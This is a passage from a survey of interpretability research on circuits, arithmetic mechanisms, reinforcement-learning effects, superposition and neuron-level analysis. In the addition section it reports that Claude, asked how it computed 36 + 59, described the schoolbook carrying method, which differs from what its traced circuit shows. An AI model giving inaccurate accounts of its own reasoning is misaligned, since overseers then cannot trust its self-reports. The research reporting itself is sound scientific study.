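Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits carries over from one model to another but the circuits do not. By Xu's count, no two of the 12 cells have the same main heads with effects of comparable size. That count depends on what counts as comparable, since OLMo and OLMoE both relied mainly on previous-token heads for the binding task, with effects only 6 points apart.

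The successor results are also less clear than they look, because all five heads that Xu removed from OLMo were in the first layer, and removing random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average. Most of the 81-point drop may therefore come from damage to the model's basic processing of its input.

When Xu removed the five strongest name movers from Pythia 1B, its accuracy on the indirect-object task rose by 7 points. This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found functioning name movers in models of this size, but the two studies chose heads differently. Xu selected them by their attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose removal made the model worse. Xu also found that removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy from 90 to 38 per cent and made the model favour "John". The later stages of the familiar circuit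 therefore do seem to matter in Pythia, even though removing the name movers alone does not show this.

The role of the previous-token heads is harder to explain. They could be passing information to the induction heads that feed the first stage of the circuit, but this can't be their only role, because removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by only 1 point. When Xu removed the previous-token heads, the model's accuracy at the greater-than task didn't change, so the removal hadn't simply broken the model.

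Accuracy is a poor measure of whether the S-inhibition heads contribute in OLMoE. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in nearly every indirect-object prompt, but its accuracy was only 59 per cent because it often ranked some other word above both names. Removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changed that figure, but it reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95, which shows that the heads do contribute.

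Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many of their circuits on previous-token heads. This would be useful to know because the design is common, but the evidence comes from three tasks in one model. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so the differences might be due to the random seed as much as to the architecture or the text. The results also call for caution because GPT-2 small fails the indirect-object task in Xu's test, even though Wang and colleagues originally worked out the circuit for that task in the same model.

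The safest lesson is that researchers looking for a known circuit in a new model can identify the wrong attention heads if they match them by attention pattern alone. In Pythia, the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern for the binding task reduced accuracy, which rose from 49 to 86 per cent when Xu removed them. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the prompt, and their attention to the cities was a side effect.

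### From brackets to English

Researchers can switch the training text partway through training to see how the change affects a mechanism. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on artificial languages made of brackets, a stage they call pre-pretraining, and then on ordinary English.

The simplest language has one kind of bracket, and every bracket that opens must close, as in "((()))". Another has many kinds, which must nest properly, as in "([{}])". The most useful one also has many kinds but allows them to cross, as in "([{])}". To predict which brackets can close next, a model must track the ones still open. This is similar to tracking a subject until its verb appears.

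Training first on brackets helped the models learn English. A 1-billion-parameter model that started with about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model without bracket training reached after 1.63 billion. Starting with random strings made the results worse, so the longer run alone does not explain the benefit. Too much bracket training also made the results worse.

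Hu and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible in a 160-million-parameter model. After the bracket stage, they pruned half of the attention heads, keeping those that best preserved bracket prediction. They trained the full model on English and tested the kept heads again. On English text and minimal pairs, these heads did much better than the other half and better than random selections of the same size. They did not match the full model, so the other heads had also learned something useful. Removing those other heads reduced performance more on word forms than on sentence structure.

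The heads formed on brackets therefore remained important after the training text changed. This doesn't show that they still ran the same algorithm, because a head can stay important while its role changes, as happened with the heads that switched from induction to function vectors. English training might also have built on the bracket heads only because they already existed. Patching their activations on matched bracket strings and English sentences would better test whether they do the same thing in both.

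A frontier system is even less closely related to a story model, because it does not inherit the story model's parameters. The bracket experiment shows that a network can keep useful parts it already has. To learn whether a new network would form them, a researcher would have to look for similar heads in a model trained only on English.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A circuit that persists in larger models could still disappear during training after pretraining. The earliest evidence suggested that circuits can survive this training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how models keep track of which object is in which box, before and after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at the task but used mostly the same circuit. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned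 models, it outperformed the entire original model. Both versions tracked the position of the correct object, and fine-tuning mainly improved how the model used that information.

Training a model to reason at length may change more. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after two kinds of training. In one, the model imitated written-out reasoning, often from a stronger model (distillation). In the other, it learned by GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against one another. Imitation added many attention heads to the circuits, and most stayed. After distillation, about two-thirds of the original heads were still active. GRPO added few heads, and these came and went during training as the reward rose and fell.

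It is less clear that the new heads do the reasoning. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing them lowered the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. The competition has 30 problems, so the first change amounts to one problem and the second to four. Park and colleagues also traced each model's circuits on the typical opening of its own answers, so the text differed between the two kinds of model. Some heads may therefore look new only because the reasoning models begin their answers differently.

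Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. They estimated the importance of every connection while each model solved mathematics problems that both models in its pair got right. Reinforcement learning generally raised the connections' average importance and spread importance over more of them. On one set of college problems, though, average importance fell slightly for one of the models in three of the four settings tested. Training directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without the model generating new ones as it learned, had no consistent effect. These averages describe how activity spreads through a network, but they don't show whether any particular circuit survived.

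The largest changes from reinforcement learning may have little to do with reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from every stage of training, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics substantially changed only about ten features, mostly in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step.

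To test what these features did, Du and colleagues added them to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5 to 19 per cent, about the same as after reinforcement learning. The share that were correct in any format changed much less. Most of the early improvement had come from presenting answers in a form the grader could read. When they continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30 to 41 per cent, so longer training can do more than improve formatting.

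In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a compatible conclusion from a model's outputs alone. They found that reinforcement learning mostly selected among and refined strategies the model had already learned.

These results make it plausible that many circuits from pretraining survive reinforcement learning, at least when models with up to 7 billion parameters are trained fairly briefly on mathematics. They are weaker evidence about a system like DeepSeek-V4, which was trained in its final stage to imitate specialist models. Imitation added more heads than any other kind of training that Park and colleagues compared.

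## Addition, from modular arithmetic in toy models to Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have analyzed how addition works in one-layer networks, in open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Few other mechanisms have been studied across such a wide range of models. The smallest of these networks process only numbers, so they are even further from a frontier system than a story model is.

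### Addition as rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, where three hours after ten is one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

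The trained network places numbers on circles. For each of a few frequencies k, it represents the number a as

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, each step around the circle is about 51 degrees, so 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. Their sum is 463 degrees, which is one full turn plus 103 degrees. That is the position of 2, which is the correct answer for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

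The network has only the coordinates, so it combines them using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 5 and 4, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of the angle for 2. The attention and MLP layers compute these products approximately. The network then scores every possible answer c by

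score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over the frequencies. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with two frequencies:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

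The second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because each frequency has a different highest-scoring wrong answer. With a modulus of 113, more than one frequency is essential, because some wrong answer would score 0.998 on any single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in their main network. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits, and 433 of its 512 neurons worked mostly at a single frequency. Removing any one of the five from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 per cent. Explanations of trained networks are rarely this complete, but the researchers warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

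### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock algorithm and show that a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others in which every head gave both numbers the same fixed weight. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and placed numbers on circles.

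The clock has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible. The network with fixed attention instead averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, much like finding which slice of a pizza a topping is on. This takes absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. The score becomes

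score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. In the modulo-7 example with k = 1, the numbers 5 and 4 are neighbours and the factor is 0.90. But 5 and 1 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the right answer scores only 0.22. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network compensated for low scores on one circle by using several. It got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

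As Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed ordinary attention into fixed attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched, so changing the width alone could change the algorithm while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of one-layer networks passed a strict test for placing numbers on circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Many of these networks had weakened attention, so the shares for ordinary transformers may differ. Even so, the results count against the convergence premise, because the best-understood algorithm was already uncommon in two-layer networks.

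*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the clusters leave only one. Whether the two networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how abstractly the mechanism is described. Predicting which sums will be hard for a network still requires knowing which version it uses.

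### Helices and heuristics

In ordinary addition the answer doesn't wrap around, so a language model also has to represent how large a number is. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that all three represent a number a roughly as a helix, built from

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

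The first term grows steadily with the number, while the others trace circles. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

To test this, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses to add, though it worked less well on three of five other tasks, including integer division.

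Kantamneni and Tegmark then found that a few attention heads copy both helices to the end of the prompt, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They call this the clock algorithm, but their evidence doesn't establish that, because they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, which is the step that distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other two models.

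Applying the toy network's scoring rule to 36 + 59 shows why a model needs both short and long periods. If the four periods were weighted equally, the correct answer, 95, would score 4.0, while 94 would score 1.1 and 85 would score 3.8. The short periods determine the last digit, and only the period of 100 separates 95 from 85. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar split, which Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 in a GPT-2 XL model fine-tuned on addition. The model's MLPs used long periods to approximate the size of the answer, and its attention layers used short periods to compute remainders.

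Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion after studying all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. In the smaller Llama model, they found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for the circuit to work. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers call these neurons a bag of heuristics because each one slightly raises the logit of the right answer and no overall procedure seems to organise them.

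They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the heuristic covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although they had suspected that it fails when too few heuristics apply. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

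The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic, but its response also repeats every 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves, and replacing the real inputs with these descriptions preserved about 75 per cent of performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves play a part but call them only a partial view. Their range heuristics support this, because it takes many waves to pick out the numbers from 150 to 180. Whether the neurons together carry out one procedure remains in dispute. Neither set of tests can settle this, because one shows how the model represents numbers and the other shows which neurons it needs.

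### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method for following a computation through a much larger model. The method trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features of which only a few are active on any one input. A sparse autoencoder uses similar features, but it reconstructs the activations it is given. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

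From this they build an attribution graph, a map of the features that are active on one prompt and how they affect one another. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w is the weight between the two. A feature's total input is the sum of the arrows leading into it, so a researcher can trace an answer back to the prompt. The sums come out exactly only because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed and adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The researchers then prune the graph and test it by changing features in the real model.

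For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths. In the path that handles the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which supports sums ending in 5. Other paths work with approximate size, so a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate features for a sum near 92. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

The features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" act like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs something like them. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If one feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its combined input from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would be just as high, because those sums use the same four numbers. It would therefore also respond to at least one of them, although neither makes 5. A feature can't detect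 a sum directly from the two numbers, so the model must use an intermediate step.

Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path.

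Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the same table entry was also active in text that wasn't an arithmetic problem. In a list of scientific references, it was active just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When they replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which is not what the graph shows.

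A small 18-layer model that Anthropic studied alongside Claude has the same structure for addition, though the patterns are less clear. This supports the persistence premise for a small model trained on general text. It is weaker support for transfer from a network trained only on numbers or only on children's stories.

### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. When the transcoder fully replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Error nodes correct the mismatch for any single prompt, but the computation they stand for remains unexplained. In one disguised request for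 malware, error nodes made up almost all of the graph over the disguised words, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

Holding attention fixed is a particular problem here because it hides induction heads. When Claude completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended there. The method that explains a production model most fully therefore can't check whether that model uses induction heads, the best-known mechanism from small models.

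The transcoder might also reach the same outputs as the model in a different way. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested this on GPT-2 small with the greater-than task, in which the model is given the year a war started and predicts the last two digits of the year it ended. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons that boost years after the start date. The transcoder found relevant features, but the most influential one boosted large numbers whatever the start date was, so it would boost 62 even for a war that started in 1790. Goodfire examined each feature's direct effect separately, so the features' combined effect might still depend on the start date.

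The evidence on addition is stronger than these limits suggest, because the researchers also studied the weights between features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The connections broadly matched those in the graph for 36 + 59.

### How much of the toy carried over

The periodic coding of numbers carried over best. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how models represent the numbers 0 to 999 before any layer has processed them. In every model tested, including newer ones such as Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, these representations had strong periods of 2, 5 and 10, which match the base-ten system people use to write numbers. The toy network's frequencies had no such connection to base ten.

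A strong period is weak evidence on its own, because the same periods appear in plain counts of how often each number occurs in text. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple classifier could recover a number's remainder. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85 for remainders after division by 10. An LSTM trained on the same text scored at chance, even though its period of 10 was stronger. This is possible because the average position of numbers ending in 3 can differ from that of numbers ending in 4 while the individual numbers are so scattered that the two groups overlap. Pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters scored almost perfectly on the classifier test.

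Story models might well fail this test. When the researchers allowed at most two numbers in each training passage, or cut the passages to a few tokens, the classifier did much worse on remainders after division by 5 and 10. Children's stories contain few numbers, so they probably don't give a model enough evidence to learn a usable version of this code.

Only part of the full algorithm carried over. Calendar questions are the fairest test, because months wrap around as the toy model's numbers do, and language models represent them on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. A researcher who knew only the toy model would have expected Llama to rotate the circle instead.

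They showed this by patching activations between tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". Activations from a question asking for the month six months after August made it complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. The answer 114 makes sense if the model relies on periods such as 2, 5 and 10, since adding 100 doesn't change the remainder for any of them. On month questions the model got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, patching still recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

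The details of that addition resemble the toy model's. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons in one layer, grouped in clusters that each handle one period, much as most of the toy model's neurons each handled one frequency. But they had to amplify the periodic signals tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably, so other signals may matter. They also studied only one model, which is no newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

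The toy model does not cover Claude 3.5 Haiku's path for approximate size. Modulo 113, the numbers 112 and 0 are neighbours, and no answer is larger than another in any useful sense. Estimating the size of a sum would not have helped the toy network, so even a perfect account of that network would not have led anyone to look for features meaning "near 92".

Ordinary addition would have been a better training task, but even then the result depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Fu and colleagues found that models learned circular representations when trained on sums too long for one token, where each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000. When the whole answer fitted in one token, whether the models learned such representations depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training.

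## Superposition, from toy networks to production models

Superposition is a theory of how networks store features, and much of the research on large models has relied on it. The theory draws heavily on work with very small networks that process no language. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied these networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and warned that it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real ones. By late 2026, researchers had good evidence that part of the theory does not describe large language models well.

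### A network with too few dimensions

The toy network compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and is trained to restore the original from it. Each number is the strength of one feature, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular famous person. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists the assumptions behind these inputs: any one feature is rarely present, there are far more features than neurons, and some features matter more than others.

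To imitate this, Elhage and colleagues set each feature xᵢ to zero with probability S and otherwise drew it at random between 0 and 1. The network then computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has fewer entries than x, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and added up over all features and inputs:

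L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If the features are nearly always active, the network gives each of the most important ones its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and drops the rest. It stores more features when they are rarely active. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept two features when they were nearly always active. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

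### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose there are two equally important features and only one dimension, and each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. The network could store only feature 1 and always guess the average for feature 2. Or it could store them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that

h = x₁ − x₂, x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

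If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is −0.5 and the outputs are 0 and 0.5, also correct. The method fails only when both features are active. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is off by 0.5, the smaller of the two inputs.

The average loss from storing one feature is the variance of the other, p/3 − p²/4. The average loss from storing both is p²/3. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². Each feature then adds the square of the smaller value to the loss, and that square averages 1/6.

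| Chance that a feature is active | Loss from storing one | Loss from storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

As features become rarer, the loss from dropping one falls roughly in proportion to p, but the loss from collisions falls in proportion to p². With these weights, overlap gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7. If feature 2 is a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 0.16, because collisions also damage the more important feature.

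The ReLU is essential because, without it, an input of 0.8 for feature 1 would also produce −0.8 for feature 2, and storing both features with these weights would always be worse than storing one.

Real networks have far more room for superposition than toy ones. A space with m dimensions has only m perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that a trained network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. This would explain why a single neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

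### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

If real networks work this way, researchers should be able to recover the imagined larger network by undoing the compression. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. In the classic version, it learns to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x is now the model's activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and the f's are the feature strengths, none of them negative. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

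In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained autoencoders on the activations of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They found features, such as ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, that individual neurons did not represent cleanly. In 2024 they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. Many of the features they found were also easy to interpret. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages.

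Anthropic could also use the features to steer the model. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes a public demonstration in which Anthropic held the bridge feature at an artificially high level, and Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything.

The method carried over from a one-layer model to a production model, which many researchers had doubted. This result supports the theory behind the method less strongly than it supports the method itself, because a direction can be easy to label and useful for steering without being one of the units the model computes with. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on common measures of interpretability, so high scores don't show that the features reflect anything the network learned.

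### What the autoencoders missed

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to about a third of the variation in its activations unexplained. Other problems came from the method itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two, called splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones, so the list of features depends on the size the researcher chose. In absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of its examples. For instance, a feature for words that start with S might not respond to "snake", because a separate feature for "snake" already includes that information. The penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature is active than when two are.

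The features also vary with the autoencoder's random seed, as Paulo and Belrose found. And Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods often outperform sparse autoencoders, citing two studies from 2025. The simplest supervised method is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples to estimate

P(concept present) = σ(w·x + c)

where σ turns any number into a probability. A probe has the advantage that someone has told it what to look for. Even so, if an autoencoder had isolated the concept cleanly, its feature should be hard for a probe to beat.

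With most language models, nobody can check an autoencoder's features against the true ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made this possible with a five-layer model trained on TinyStories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could contribute at any position, so its output was a sum of at most eight known vectors. They gave a sparse autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones, then compared what it learned with the real vectors. The average cosine between a real vector and its closest match was only 0.47. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71.

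They also trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons combined about 150 of the original neurons. This shows that superposition can occur in a network that processes language. But the experiment required the ordinary MLP to compress a computation that already had thousands of specialised neurons, so it doesn't show how often models arrive at superposition on their own.

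Superposition also makes it harder to describe how features affect one another. If a feature writes direction d and a later component reads direction r, the connection between them has strength r·d. When directions overlap slightly, this number is rarely zero, even if the connection does nothing useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such connections a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of on one prompt at a time. They studied attribution graphs, the method behind the analysis of 36 + 59 in Claude, mainly to avoid these connections.

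Autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them a valuable tool. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted its main focus from reverse-engineering whole models to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor reasoning that models don't write down, so the shift is not in itself a judgement on superposition.

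### Back to single neurons

Several groups found that neurons were a better unit of analysis than most researchers had assumed. Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had underrated neurons by using the MLP's output instead of neuron activations. The network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, whereas each entry in the output mixes contributions from all the neurons. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

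They also changed how they chose the neurons. Their method scores a neuron as

importance = (activation on the prompt − activation on an altered prompt) × gradient

where the altered prompt might change "parents" to "parent". The gradient estimates how much a small change in the neuron would affect the model's preference for the right verb. It comes from a simplified copy of the model that holds attention patterns and some other quantities fixed, but the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them nearly eliminated it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so this is a very small circuit.

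The neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily easy to interpret, because all 200 could also do other work in text that doesn't involve agreement. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons don't do unrelated jobs like this. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped to popularise the idea of superposition.

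The argument depends on how neurons work in most recent models. There, a neuron's activation is a product,

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where g and u are learned vectors. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron therefore adds its output vector to the residual stream on some inputs and subtracts it on others. A researcher who lumps the two together may see two unrelated jobs in a neuron that has one for each sign.

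After separating the signs, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these half-neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Anthropic studied that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

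Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that branch out into related meanings during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of examples from the end of training might look arbitrary even though each step made sense.

The figure of 90 per cent comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job is a matter of judgment.

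Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They wrote a description of each neuron, which another model used to distinguish passages that the neuron responded to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating a neuron from its description recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing it. However, some neurons responded to unrelated topics, including one that responded mostly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes.

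Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the Gospel of John. These topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

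This result is stronger evidence against mixed neurons than a list of similar inputs would be, because a neuron whose output vector combined cats with cars would contribute both whenever it responded to either. But the result depends on how well the tool for reading output vectors captures what those vectors do.

Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness.

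### How many neurons one prediction needs

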